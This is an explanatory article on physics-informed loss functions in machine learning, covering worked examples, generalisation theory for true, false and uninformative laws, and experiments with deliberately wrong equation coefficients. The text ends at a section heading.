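# Physics-informed losses as inductive biases: when a governing law helps a model generalise and when it imposes irrelevant structure

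## What a physics-informed loss is and what it could improve

A physics-informed loss is a training objective for a machine-learning model that adds a penalty for violating a known law to the usual penalty for fitting the data poorly. The law may be a differential equation for the flow of heat or water, the conservation of mass or energy, or, in finance, the condition that no trade yields a riskless profit at no cost. Scientists and engineers use such losses mainly where measurements are scarce or noisy but the governing equation is well established, hoping that the equation will make up for some of the missing data.

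A physics-informed loss may not help a model generalise even when its equation is correct, because the model may have to predict conditions that nobody measured or a quantity that does not appear in the equation.

### The loss, worked by hand

Training a model means adjusting its parameters until a single number, the loss, is as small as possible. In ordinary supervised learning the loss is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the measurements. Liu and Chowdhury (2023), in *Deep Learning with Physics Priors as Generalized Regularizers*, add one term to it:

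L = (1/N) Σ (û(tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ · (1/M) Σ r(sⱼ)²

The first sum is the data error over N measurements uᵢ taken at times tᵢ, where û is the model's output. The second is the mean squared residual over M chosen times sⱼ. A residual r is the amount by which û fails to satisfy the law's equation at a given point. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much the law counts relative to the fit to the data, and at λ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary training loss.

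A cooling cup of coffee illustrates the formula. Let u be the coffee's temperature above that of the room, in degrees, and t the time in hours. Newton's law of cooling is du/dt = −ku, so the coffee cools faster when it is hotter, at a rate set by the constant k. Suppose k is 1 per hour and the coffee starts 60 degrees above the room, so that the true value of u is 60e^(−t). A poor thermometer gives readings for u of 62 at the start, 20 after one hour and 10 after two.

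Infinitely many curves pass through three points. One of them is the parabola û(t) = 62 − 58t + 16t², whose data error is exactly zero. To get its residual, move everything in the law to one side, r = dû/dt + kû, and put the curve in. Its slope is −58 + 32t. At half an hour the curve stands at 62 − 29 + 4 = 37 and its slope is −58 + 16 = −42, so the residual is −42 + 37 = −5. The parabola is falling 5 degrees per hour faster than a cup that warm should. Two more points go the same way:

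| Time (hours) | Value û | Slope dû/dt | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | −42 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 11 | −10 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 17 | 22 | 39 |

By two and a half hours the parabola has turned upward and predicts that the coffee is warming by 22 degrees an hour in a cool room. Its mean squared residual is (25 + 1 + 1521)/3, or about 516. The true curve, 60e^(−t), misses each reading by about 2 degrees, which gives it a data error of 3.9, but its residual is zero everywhere. The parabola has the lower loss without the penalty, but the true curve has the lower loss once the penalty weight exceeds about 0.008. The choice between them matters most after the last reading. At three hours the parabola predicts that the coffee is 32 degrees above room temperature, when it is actually 3 degrees above.

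The same arithmetic applies to a neural network as to a parabola. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Tahimi (2026) works through it by hand for a network with 22 parameters and the same decay equation. Before training, the network's output at t = 0.5 is 0.1768 and its slope is 0.5513, so the residual is 0.7281; the output is rising when it should be falling. After training on only the equation and the starting value, the network matches the exact solution with a relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the solution) of about 0.04 percent. Tahimi attaches λ to the starting-value term, so a larger λ gives the law less relative weight, which matters when comparing penalty weights between papers.

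### Where the penalty applies, and how strictly

The three times in the table are collocation points, where training computes the residual. They need no labels, because computing a residual takes only the model and the equation. They also need not coincide with the measurement times, as *Solving differential equations using physics informed deep learning* (2023) notes. The law can therefore add information that the readings lack. In the cup example, nearly all the penalty comes from the point at 2.5 hours, after the last reading. If the modeller had used only the points at 0.5 and 1.5 hours, the parabola's mean squared residual would have been 13 instead of 516, and the parabola would have kept the lower loss up to a penalty weight of about 0.3.

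So the modeller has to choose where to place the collocation points. For a body cooling from 100 degrees in surroundings at 25, *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses 40 collocation points, drawn from a distribution estimated on 4,000 candidates. In field work, collocation points often cover areas that have no instruments. Salis, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *Pure and Physics-Guided Deep Learning Approaches for Spatio-Temporal Groundwater Level Prediction*, compute the data error at 28 sensors in Piedmont, Italy, and the residual of the groundwater flow equation on a regular grid over the whole area.

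A penalty is a soft constraint, so the model can break the law if doing so improves its fit to the data enough. A hard constraint is built into the model, so no setting of the parameters can break it. For the coffee, a hard constraint would be a model of the form Ae^(−t) with only the starting value A left to learn. According to Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, hard constraints shrink the set of functions a model can represent, whereas soft constraints leave that set unchanged and guide the search within it. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) formalises an intermediate version, which allows every function whose summed squared residual stays below a fixed tolerance.

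The effect of this softness shows when a model runs for a long time. In *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics*, Heightman and Płodzień (2025) train two copies of one network on the same trajectory of a damped spring, one with the equation of motion in its loss and one without. When both are run to ten times the length of the training period, the copy with the penalty stays closer to the true trajectory, but both become badly wrong. Heightman and Płodzień attribute this to the law not being hard-coded. Another likely reason is that their formula takes the penalty over a batch of the training times, so nothing in the training constrained the model at later times, much as in the cup example without its third collocation point.

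### The law as an inductive bias

Three readings are not enough to choose between the parabola and the exponential, so the choice has to depend on something other than the data. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes an inductive bias as whatever allows a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another "independent of the observed data". Every learner needs one, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of data equally well. But a bias that does not match the data makes predictions worse, as *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction* (2025) warns.

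Neighbouring fields use the term "inductive bias" differently. Many writers on physics and machine learning reserve it for laws built into a model's architecture and call penalties in the loss a "learning bias". Salis and colleagues follow that convention but grant that a penalty is also an inductive bias in the broader sense. The broader sense suits the present question better, because with either a penalty or an architecture one has to ask which solutions it favours and whether those are the right ones.

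There is a decent argument for preferring a soft constraint when the law is in doubt. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible model with a mild preference for certain solutions, rather than a model that can represent only those solutions. In one of Wilson's examples, the data were molecules, whose properties do not change when the molecule rotates. A model with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well on them as a model with the symmetry built in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version did much better. A physics-informed loss involves the same kind of trade-off, although a differential equation is not a symmetry, and data can override a soft preference only where there are data.

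The usual argument for physics-informed losses is that the law acts as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting noise. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2019) made this argument in *Physics-informed neural networks*, which gave the method its current form and credited earlier work by Psichogios and Ungar and by Lagaris and colleagues. They wrote that prior knowledge can serve as "a regularization agent that constrains the space of admissible solutions", and that a network can then generalise well from only a few examples. Their loss added the two terms without a penalty weight.

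Their evidence was striking, though it came from a favourable test case. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, the preprint that preceded the article, Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) trained a network with 3,021 parameters on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a steep front forms. The network had only 100 known values, all at the starting time or on the boundary. With 10,000 collocation points, the relative error over the whole domain was 0.07 percent, rising to about 4 percent when only 20 values were known. The results were also erratic. With 100 known values, going from 2,000 to 4,000 collocation points raised the error from about 7 percent to 27 percent. Raissi and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees that training finds the best solution.

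The experiment shows that a law can supply nearly all the information about a solution. But the equation in the loss was the same one that defined the correct answer, the known values were exact, and the network's output was the quantity in the equation. Few applications outside simulation meet all three conditions.

Liu and Chowdhury assume instead that the available law is only approximate, and compare the physics penalty with weight decay, a standard regulariser that penalises large parameters. Weight decay favours smooth functions whatever the subject. A residual penalty favours curves that satisfy the law, so it can help more than weight decay when the law is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Because nobody knows beforehand how far off the law is, they tune λ along with the model.

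Published results are favourable on the whole. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies that used physical knowledge, in losses and in other ways, to detect faults in machines and predict their failure, and found consistent gains in predictive performance over conventional baselines. They also concluded that the evidence does not yet support some of the larger claims that physical knowledge overcomes the weaknesses of purely data-driven models, of which poor generalisation is listed first. Some of the gap between claims and evidence comes from using "generalise" loosely and not asking which part of the model the law constrains.

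### Penalising the output or a latent state

In the cup example, the penalty applies to the prediction itself. Many models make their predictions indirectly. They compress recent measurements into a set of internal variables, the latent state z, and move that state forward in time. A further learned function, the read-out, then computes the prediction y = g(z). The modeller can apply the penalty to either y or z, and the two choices are far from equivalent.

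Suppose the latent state is a single number that obeys the cooling law perfectly, dz/dt = −kz, and the read-out squares it, so y = z². Then dy/dt = 2z · dz/dt = −2ky. The latent residual is zero, yet the output decays twice as fast as the law requires. A more flexible read-out g can depart further from the law. Within one run z falls steadily, so each value of z occurs at only one moment, and g can turn it into any curve over time, including the upward-turning parabola. The remaining restriction is across runs. Because every cup shares the same read-out, a cup that starts cooler has to repeat the later part of a hotter cup's curve. This restriction is sensible for temperature but may be pointless or wrong for some other output.

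The word "latent" has caused some confusion on this point. Raissi and colleagues call the solution of their equation latent, or hidden, by which they mean that nobody has measured it everywhere. The solution is their network's output, and their penalty applies to that output.

### Three things "generalising" can mean

In its weakest sense, generalising means being accurate on new samples of the same kind, such as another reading from the same cup during the same two hours, or readings from similar cups in the same kitchen. The law can help here by averaging out noise, as in the worked example, and it can help more when there are fewer readings. With thousands of good readings, an ordinary network would learn the curve without the law.

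A harder test is out-of-distribution prediction, where the inputs, parameters, times or regimes are unlike those in training. For example, the coffee might be five hours old, or the mug might have thin walls. At five hours, the equation still holds with the same k, and adding a collocation point there requires no new measurement. In the thin mug, the equation has the same form but k is larger, so a penalty that uses the old k pushes the model towards the wrong curve. A law carries over to new conditions only as far as its constants do, unless the model can relearn them.

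Out-of-target prediction means predicting a quantity other than the one the law governs, using a latent state that the law has shaped. For example, a model whose latent state obeys the cooling law might have to predict how much water evaporates from the cup. Evaporation depends on temperature, so a better estimate of temperature should help the model predict evaporation. But this benefit depends on a relation between the two quantities that the loss does not include.

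### Three ways a law can fail to help

The clearest failure occurs when the law is wrong, as when the loss uses k = 0.5 but the cup cools at k = 1. The correct curve then has a residual of −u + 0.5u = −0.5u, about −18 at half an hour, so the loss penalises the right answer. Liu and Chowdhury derive the general result that if a network reproduced the real process perfectly, its residual would equal the difference between the law in the loss and the law of the process. Adding collocation points does not remove this residual.

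A true law can also disagree with the measurements. If the coffee cools as Newton's law requires but the thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the readings settle at 5 degrees above room temperature, and a curve that follows them has a constant residual of 5. The penalty can then bring the model closer to the coffee's real temperature but make it worse at predicting the next reading. Test data usually consist of readings, so the experimenter will record a loss of accuracy. A false law and a faulty instrument are both cases of misspecification, in which the law in the loss doesn't match the process that produced the data. The remedy is to correct the law in the first case and to model the instrument in the second.

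Finally, the law may be true and the measurements may obey it, while knowing the law does not help predict the target. If someone drinks their coffee at eleven every morning, hot or cold, the cooling equation does not help predict when they will drink it. Penalising the latent state of a model that predicts this time is at best harmless, and can make the prediction worse if training uses part of the latent state for temperature when the prediction needed it. This failure is the easiest of the three to miss, because the residual is small and the temperatures are accurate, so the usual checks on the physics pass. Only a comparison with the same model trained without the penalty would show that the penalty had not helped.

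## Theory: how much a correct, false or silent law changes the error

Training a model with and without the penalty shows whether a law helped on one dataset. For simple enough models, we can also calculate beforehand how much the law should help or hurt. Most of this analysis concerns a trade-off that can be shown with only two unknowns. The penalty reduces the error due to noise but adds an error of its own if the law is false.

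### Two tanks and one law

An engineer wants to know the water levels θ₁ and θ₂ in two tanks that a pipe connects. The engineer has one reading of each level, y₁ and y₂, and each reading has random noise with variance s². Connected tanks should settle at the same level, so the law is θ₁ − θ₂ = 0. The penalised estimate minimises

(θ₁ − y₁)² + (θ₂ − y₂)² + μ(θ₁ − θ₂)²

Here μ (mu) is the penalty weight, which was λ in the cup example. The papers below use λ for a separate penalty on roughness.

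Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the two levels, which the penalty links, into two independent problems. Let m = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 be the mean direction and d = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2 the difference direction. Dividing by √2 keeps the noise variance in each at s². The penalty becomes 2μd², which does not involve m, so the best estimate of m is still the raw reading. For d, the engineer minimises (d − y_d)² + 2μd², where y_d is the measured value of d. This shrinks the estimate of d towards zero, from y_d to cy_d, where c = 1/(1 + 2μ).

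The mean squared error of the shrunken estimate is c²s² + (1 − c)²d². The first term, the variance, comes from noise and falls as the penalty grows. The second term, the squared bias, comes from pulling the estimate towards a law that does not hold, and it rises with the penalty. With s = 1, the errors are as follows.

| Penalty weight μ | Error in m | Error in d, law true (d = 0) | Error in d, law false (d = 2) |
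|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 4 |

An infinite penalty reduces the error in d from 1 to 0 if the law is true, but raises it from 1 to 4 if the true d is 2. A small penalty still helps a little in the second case, where the best weight, 1/8, lowers the error to 0.8. But the best weight is s²/(2d²), so the engineer would need to know d to calculate it, and d is what the readings are meant to estimate.

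A false law can also help when it is enforced with an infinite penalty. The error is smaller than with no penalty whenever the law is wrong by less than the noise (d < s). This advantage disappears as readings accumulate. Suppose d is 0.5 and the engineer averages n readings of each tank, so that the noise variance falls to 1/n. The infinite penalty leaves an error of 0.25 for any n. That is smaller than the error of the plain average with up to three readings per tank, but 25 times as large with a hundred. The best penalty weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

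The law's effect on the error depends on what the engineer wants to predict. The total amount of water depends only on m (if the tanks are alike), so the law has no effect on that prediction, whether it is true or false and whatever its weight. The flow through the pipe depends on d, so the law can remove all of the error or quadruple it. The level of a single tank depends equally on m and d, and its error is the average of their errors. At infinite weight, a true law halves that error from 1 to 0.5, while a false law raises it to 2.5 when d = 2.

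### A penalty on functions

An unknown function has infinitely many directions instead of two, but much the same analysis works if the law is linear. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, consider n noisy readings Yᵢ of an unknown function f* at random points Xᵢ. Their estimate is the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖² + μ ∫ (Df)²

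D is a linear differential operator, and Df is the residual. Each term in Df is f or one of its derivatives, multiplied by a coefficient that does not depend on f. For the cooling law, Df is df/dt + kf. Burgers' equation cannot be written this way because it multiplies the solution by its own derivative.

The middle term penalises rough functions. Without it, the method can fail even for very simple laws, because the law penalty alone may not tie a function's value at one point to its values nearby. The function that minimises the other two terms may then be zero everywhere, whatever the readings.

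Doumèche and colleagues prove that this minimisation is a form of kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point as a weighted combination of the readings. A function of two points, the kernel, determines how strongly a reading at one point affects the prediction at another. Adding a law to the loss therefore amounts to changing the kernel. This is useful because statisticians already know how to calculate the accuracy of kernel regression.

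The link with the tank example is easiest to see for periodic functions, which are sums of waves. If the law is df/dx = 0, which makes f constant, the penalty on a wave of frequency k is λ(1 + k²) + μk² per unit of squared amplitude. For the constant wave, with k = 0, the penalty is only λ, however large μ is. This wave corresponds to m in the tank example, and the other waves correspond to d.

With so many directions, one needs a count of how many the penalties leave free. Statisticians use the effective dimension, in which a direction counts as 1 if the penalties do not shrink it and as nearly 0 if they shrink it almost completely. For the tanks, the effective dimension is 1 + 1/(1 + 2μ), which falls from 2 to 1 as the penalty grows. In the general bound of Doumèche and colleagues, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

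λ‖f*‖² + μ‖Df*‖² + σ² × (effective dimension)/n

apart from logarithmic factors and one smaller term. Here σ² measures the noise, and ‖Df*‖ is the physical error, the overall size of the residual that the true function itself leaves. Raising μ lowers the effective dimension and with it the last term, but it raises the middle term unless the law is exactly true. This is the same exchange of variance for bias as in the tanks.

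### How fast the error falls

For the law df/dx = 0 on an interval, Doumèche and colleagues work the bound out completely. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

(physical error) × n^(−2/3) + (a constant) × n^(−1)

If the law is exact, only the second term remains, and the error falls as fast as the error of an average of n readings, because only one constant is left to learn. If the law is even slightly false, the first term eventually dominates. It falls as n^(−2/3), the best rate any method can guarantee when we know only that the function has a first derivative of limited size. At that rate, cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many readings, compared with 100 times as many when the law is exact.

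A nearly true law still helps, because the slow term is small when the physical error is small. The slow term becomes the larger of the two at a sample size proportional to one over the cube of the physical error. Halving that error therefore keeps the law useful for about eight times as many readings.

This guarantee assumes a particular penalty weight μ, which for a false law is n^(−2/3) divided by the physical error. Nobody knows the physical error in advance. The tanks posed the same difficulty, because the best weight depended on d. Doumèche and colleagues suggest cross-validation, which means trying several weights and keeping the one that best predicts held-out readings, but their theorem does not cover a weight chosen that way.

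They also prove a weaker guarantee that does not require the physical error. If both weights shrink at a suitable rate as readings accumulate, the error falls at least as fast as in ordinary smooth regression, up to logarithmic factors, even when the law is false. This guarantee covers only the rate at large n, so the error at any given n could still be several times larger than without the law. It also doesn't apply if the modeller keeps the penalty weight fixed as the data grow.

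A small simulation agrees with the theory. The true function was either 1, which satisfies the law exactly, or 1 + 0.1|x|, which slightly violates it. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and the sample size ran from 10 to 10,000. The error fell at fitted rates of n^(−1.02) with the exact law and n^(−0.77) with the slightly false one. The second rate lies between the two theoretical rates, as expected when the error is the sum of a term that shrinks quickly and one that shrinks slowly.

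*Physics-informed kernel learning* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same four researchers, tested a more realistic law. The true function was the sum of a wave that obeys the heat equation and a smaller wave that does not. The smaller wave accounts for less than 1 percent of the function's total squared size. They compared three estimates from noisy readings: one with no law, one with a penalty weight so large that the law was practically a hard constraint, and one with a penalty weight of 100/n.

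With up to about 100 readings, the estimate with the near-hard law was clearly better than the one without the law. It then stopped improving, because no solution of the heat equation comes closer to the true function, while the estimate without the law kept improving as readings accumulated. The estimate with the shrinking weight did best overall. On small samples it tracked the near-hard estimate, and on large ones its error fell at the same rate as that of the estimate without the law but stayed lower. The tanks with d = 0.5 follow the same pattern, and there too the weight falls as 1/n. However, the experimenters chose the constant 100 themselves, to suit a law they knew to be a good approximation.

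The follow-up also computes the effective dimension numerically for laws that are exactly true. For a damped oscillator and for the heat equation on a disk, this dimension grows more slowly than any power of n, so the error should fall at nearly the n^(−1) rate. In a simulation of the oscillator, the penalised estimate did as well as a regression that used the exact formula for the solutions and had only two coefficients to learn.

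### Directions the law cannot see

In these results the error falls slowly because the law is false. The error can also fall slowly when the law is true, if the law determines little about the function. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the law is correct and analyses how much it can contribute.

Their data are n readings of the function and M observations of Df, possibly noisy. If the law gives the exact value of Df, each of the M observations is a collocation point. They split the possible functions into directions that are visible to the operator, meaning that a change along them noticeably changes Df, and directions that are invisible or nearly so. For the tanks, the operator is the difference of the two levels, so d is visible and m is invisible. For the law df/dx = 0, the constant is invisible.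 Only readings can determine the function along an invisible direction, however many collocation points are used.

Two numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the problem. The exponent α measures how rich the invisible part is, and the exponent r measures how poorly the collocation points pick out the visible part. The root-mean-square error then behaves in one of two ways:

- With few collocation points, the error is at most of the order of n^(−1/4) × M^(−(1−r)/8), so more readings and more collocation points both reduce it.
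- With many collocation points, the error is at most of the order of n^(−1/(2(1+α))), so more collocation points no longer help. This is also the rate with perfect knowledge of Df everywhere.

Once M reaches roughly n^(2(1−α)/((1+α)(1−r))), the invisible directions limit the accuracy. The final rate ranges from n^(−1/4) when α is 1 to n^(−1/2) when α is 0.

These rates look slower than those of Doumèche and colleagues only because the two papers measure error differently. Brogat-Motte and colleagues take the square root of the mean squared error, which halves every exponent. Their best rate of n^(−1/2) therefore corresponds to a mean squared error of n^(−1). The slower 2024 rate from Doumèche and colleagues, n^(−2/3) for the mean squared error, becomes n^(−1/3) for its root, which matches the 2026 formula from Brogat-Motte and colleagues at α = 1/2. The n^(−1/4) end of the range is for still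 richer classes of functions. Although the exponents match, the 2024 rate slows because the law is false, while the 2026 rate slows because a true law leaves much of the function undetermined.

One of their examples shows how the gain grows with what the law covers. The functions are periodic in several variables, and the operator adds up the second derivatives in some of those variables. A periodic function whose second derivative in one variable is zero cannot vary with that variable at all. The invisible functions are therefore those that depend only on the variables the law leaves out. For functions of four variables with about five derivatives, the formulas of Brogat-Motte and colleagues give these values:

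| Variables the law covers | α | Root-mean-square error | Increase in readings needed to halve the error | Collocation points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | n^(−0.36) | 7.0 times | none |
| 1 | 0.3 | n^(−0.38) | 6.1 times | about n^1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | n^(−0.42) | 5.3 times | about n^2.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | n^(−0.45) | 4.6 times | about n^2.7 |
| 4 | 0 | n^(−0.50) | 4.0 times | about n^3.3 |

Covering one more variable reduces the error modestly, because functions this smooth are already fairly easy to learn. The collocation points need no labels, but evaluating the law at them takes computation. With 100 readings and a law that covers two variables, n^2.2 is about 28,000 points, ignoring the unknown constants.

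In a second example, the differential information is the whole gradient. The gradient determines a function up to a constant, so the readings only have to determine that constant, and the error falls at the n^(−1/2) rate of a simple average. This guarantee requires at least n² gradient observations.

Simulations matched the overall pattern. With n fixed, adding gradient observations reduced the error at first and then stopped helping, though the curves for different n levelled off at similar values of M, which the theory does not predict. In the four-variable problem, the error fell faster when the operator covered more variables, though results varied a lot between runs. The theoretical rates are upper bounds, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave open whether any method could do better.

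They also warn against judging a model by its predictions alone. The function ε sin(x/ε²) approaches zero as ε shrinks, but its maximum slope grows without limit. A model can therefore predict values almost perfectly and still have a large residual. The reverse happens in the invisible directions. For the cup of coffee, the curve 30e^(−t) has zero residual everywhere but is wrong by half, because the cooling law does not fix the starting temperature.

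### True derivative information that hurts

In the tank example, a true law never increases the error, whatever its weight, but this is not true of every model. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies models trained on a function's gradients as well as its values. Gradient data supply the same kind of information as an exact value of Df at a collocation point, although they are not a law.

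Fisher and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values. Training adjusts only the p weights that combine the hidden units into an output. The data are n readings, each with k components of the gradient in random directions. They calculate the error in the limit where the numbers of weights, readings and input variables all grow in proportion. Parts of the derivation use a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but simulations with 100 or more input variables closely match the calculated error.

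Without gradients, the error peaks sharply when the number of weights, p, equals the number of readings, n. The model then has just enough weights to fit every reading exactly, and only one set of weights does so, even if the resulting function is erratic. With many more weights, there are many exact fits, and training can find a less erratic one. Each gradient component acts like one more reading to fit, so adding k components per reading moves the peak to p = (k+1)n. With 1,000 readings and one gradient component for each, the peak moves from 1,000 weights to 2,000. Adding gradients therefore greatly reduces the error of a model with 1,000 weights, but increases the error of one with 2,000, which was well past the original peak.

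For models with far more weights than readings, Fisher and colleagues find that gradient data cannot improve predictions of the function and can make them worse, even when the data contain no noise. Tuning the roughness penalty does not change this much, since the lowest achievable error is about the same with or without gradients. If obtaining a gradient component takes the same resources as obtaining a reading, a large model does better when all the resources go to readings. In some cases, gradient data even worsen predictions of the gradient at new points.

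This result rests on different assumptions from the n^(−1/2) rate that Brogat-Motte and colleagues obtain from gradients, which it seems to contradict. Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true function, that the number of input variables stays fixed, and that the modeller tunes the penalty weights to n and M. In Fisher and colleagues' setting, the model can learn only the linear part of the function, so the gradient of the nonlinear part acts as noise for the model even though it is correct. Fisher and colleagues also mostly compare a gradient weight of one with a weight of zero.

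Ordinary neural networks adjust their hidden layers and can make better use of gradients. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which gradients helped large networks, and suggest that one reason may be that scientific data sets often have few readings relative to the number of inputs. They prove that correct derivative information can hurt, but do not show how often it does in practice.

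### Bounds that cover nonlinear laws

Kernel results depend on the law being linear, and many important laws are not. *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* instead uses the dimension of the set of weights that satisfy the law. The model is a weighted sum of p fixed functions, and the theorem treats the law as a hard constraint on the weights. For the tanks, the allowed weights form the line θ₁ = θ₂, which has dimension 1 although there are two unknowns. For a nonlinear law the set is curved, but it still has a dimension.

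The main theorem bounds the error by a quantity that grows with the dimension of this set but only logarithmically with p. For an undamped oscillator the dimension is 2, because the starting position and velocity determine the whole motion. In the experiments, ordinary regression got worse as p increased, but regression with the law did not. Nonlinear laws also helped. The law reduced the test error from 0.72 to 0.013 for a nonlinear growth-and-decay equation with 200 weights and a solution set of dimension 1, and from 1.11 to 0.22 for a nonlinear diffusion equation with 4,020 weights and dimension 20.

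All of this assumes that the true function obeys the law and that the model can represent it. In one test, the researchers removed the oscillator's own frequency from the fixed functions. The test error was then 1.435, of which 1.430 came from the model's inability to express the solution, and nearly doubling the number of weights made no difference. The theorem also requires that different weights always give different predictions at the measured points. This is impossible with fewer readings than weights, yet the law would be most useful when readings are scarce. One of the oscillator experiments succeeded with 33 weights and 20 readings, so the theorem does not cover it.

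Hashimoto and Iwata (2026), in *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks*, analyse neural networks themselves. They expand a nonlinear law as a polynomial in the network's output, which lets them treat it as a linear operator on a much larger space. They then bound the network's behaviour using Koopman operators, which represent the composition of functions, such as a network's layers, as linear operations. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of collocation points and grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree. If the network's output has an overall size of 3, a linear law contributes a factor of about 4 and a cubic law a factor of about 39.

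Hashimoto and Iwata bound the gap between the residual at the training points and the residual elsewhere in the same region. A small gap does not show that the predictions are right. For example, the curve 30e^(−t) has a gap of zero even though it is wrong by half.

### What the theorems leave out

The kernel theorems assume linear laws, and all but those of Doumèche and colleagues assume that any law or derivative information is correct. They also describe the function that exactly minimises the loss, which a neural network may never reach. In *Physics-informed kernel learning*, Doumèche and colleagues compare their method with published results for a standard physics-informed network on an equation for a wave moving at constant speed. The law was correct and the data were exact, but at one of the higher speeds the network's relative error was 90 percent, while the kernel method's was about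 one part in ten million. A trained network's large error may therefore not be caused by the law, which makes experiments with false equations and with conflicting gradients harder to interpret.

The prediction theorems also measure error under the same conditions that produced the readings. Brogat-Motte and colleagues allow collocation points from a different region than the readings, but still average the error over the region of the readings. Their bound therefore does not reflect any benefit from a collocation point beyond the data, like the one at 2.5 hours in the cup example.

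The theorems also don't protect a modeller whose law stops holding when conditions change. Suppose the engineer tunes μ on days when the valve between the tanks is open. The levels are equal on those days, so cross-validation favours a very large weight, and nothing in the data could reveal that the law fails when the valve is nearly shut. On a day when it is nearly shut and d is 2, that weight produces an error of 4, whereas the raw reading would have had an error of 1.

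Out-of-target prediction is even further from what the theorems cover, because each theorem concerns the function that the law governs or its derivatives, with no read-out in between. To see why a read-out matters, suppose in the tank example that d varies from day to day around zero with a mean square of 4, that the latent state contains the shrunken estimate y_d/(1 + 2μ), and that a linear read-out learns to predict the flow from it. The read-out can undo the shrinking by multiplying by a larger number. With enough days of flow data, the error in d behind the prediction is 0.8 at every finite penalty weight, so the penalty has no effect. At an infinite weight the latent state is always zero, so no multiplier can recover d and the error jumps to 4.

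## Experiments with a deliberately wrong equation

When a physics-informed model does badly on real data, the law may be false, the data may be faulty, or the training may have failed. To isolate the effect of a false law, several research groups simulate a system whose equation they know, train a model with an altered version of that equation, and compare its output with the correct solution. How much error the altered equation causes, and how easy that error is to notice, depend on whether the model is also given measurements that contradict the equation.

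### A wrong coefficient with a low loss

McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, studied networks that had no such measurements. Each network had to find a solution from the equation and the correct starting and boundary values alone. McShannon and Dietrich changed one coefficient by between 5 and 200 percent and left everything else as it was. They used three systems:

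- Burgers' equation, where they changed the viscosity.
- The lid-driven cavity, a square box of fluid that circulates because the lid slides sideways. Here they changed the Reynolds number, Re, which is high when viscosity matters little.
- A convection-diffusion equation for a blob of dissolved substance that drifts and spreads, where they changed the rate of spreading.

In the coffee example, a network trained with the right starting temperature of 60 degrees but a wrong k of 0.5 will learn the curve 60e^(−0.5t). That curve starts at the right value and has no residual under the wrong equation, so its loss is zero, although it is 14 degrees too warm after two hours.

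Much the same happened in the two systems with exact solutions, where the networks solved the wrong equation fairly accurately. For Burgers' equation, the wrong viscosities changed the exact solution by 0.25 to 7.3 percent and the networks' solutions by 0.6 to 8.0 percent. For convection-diffusion, the exact solution changed by 1.5 to 35 percent and the networks' solutions by 1.9 to 40 percent.

In the cavity at Re = 400, coefficient errors of 5 to 100 percent changed the solution by 26 to 71 percent, while the training loss stayed between 0.0071 and 0.0089. Networks with the correct coefficient had a loss of 0.0088.

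The lower end of that range probably overstates the effect of the coefficient. A 5 percent error changed the solution by 32 percent and a 10 percent error by only 26 percent, both with a standard deviation between runs of nearly 20 points. In another set of cavity networks, two networks trained with the correct equation and differing only in their random starting weights were 18 percent apart on average. Networks trained with the correct equation also missed a standard benchmark solution by 10 to 63 percent. Unfinished training could therefore account for much of the difference at 5 or 10 percent, but it is less likely to explain the 71 percent change from doubling the Reynolds number.

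In some tests the wrong coefficient raised the loss, by up to about four times for the cavity at Re = 100 and for convection-diffusion. But a modeller who has trained only one network has no network with the correct coefficient to compare it with. The network with the wrong coefficient can even have the lower loss. At an intermediate stage of training, cavity networks with Re = 600 had a loss of 0.0040, compared with 0.0066 for those with the correct value of 400.

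McShannon and Dietrich attribute this to scaling. The equation multiplies the viscous term by 1/Re, so a higher Re reduces the effect of any flaw in that term. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boundary terms, which do not contain Re, made up more than 80 percent of the loss and were also lower. After longer training with a more precise optimiser, the networks trained on the correct equation had a loss of 0.00025, compared with 0.00058 for those trained on the wrong one.

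The same two researchers had published most of these loss figures four months earlier in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026). Both papers report the same results for all three systems, so they count as one body of evidence. The earlier paper treated the wrong coefficient partly as a security problem, in which an attacker alters a configuration file. A search for the worst case at Re = 100 found that training with Re = 40 gave a loss of only 0.004 and a solution that differed from the correct network's by 128 percent.

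That paper also tested six ways to catch the error, none of which worked reliably. For example, three networks with the same wrong coefficient differed more from one another than from the correct network, so their disagreement could not be used to detect the error. A volume-conservation check worked at low Reynolds numbers but gave the opposite answer at high ones.

### Reading the coefficient off a trained network

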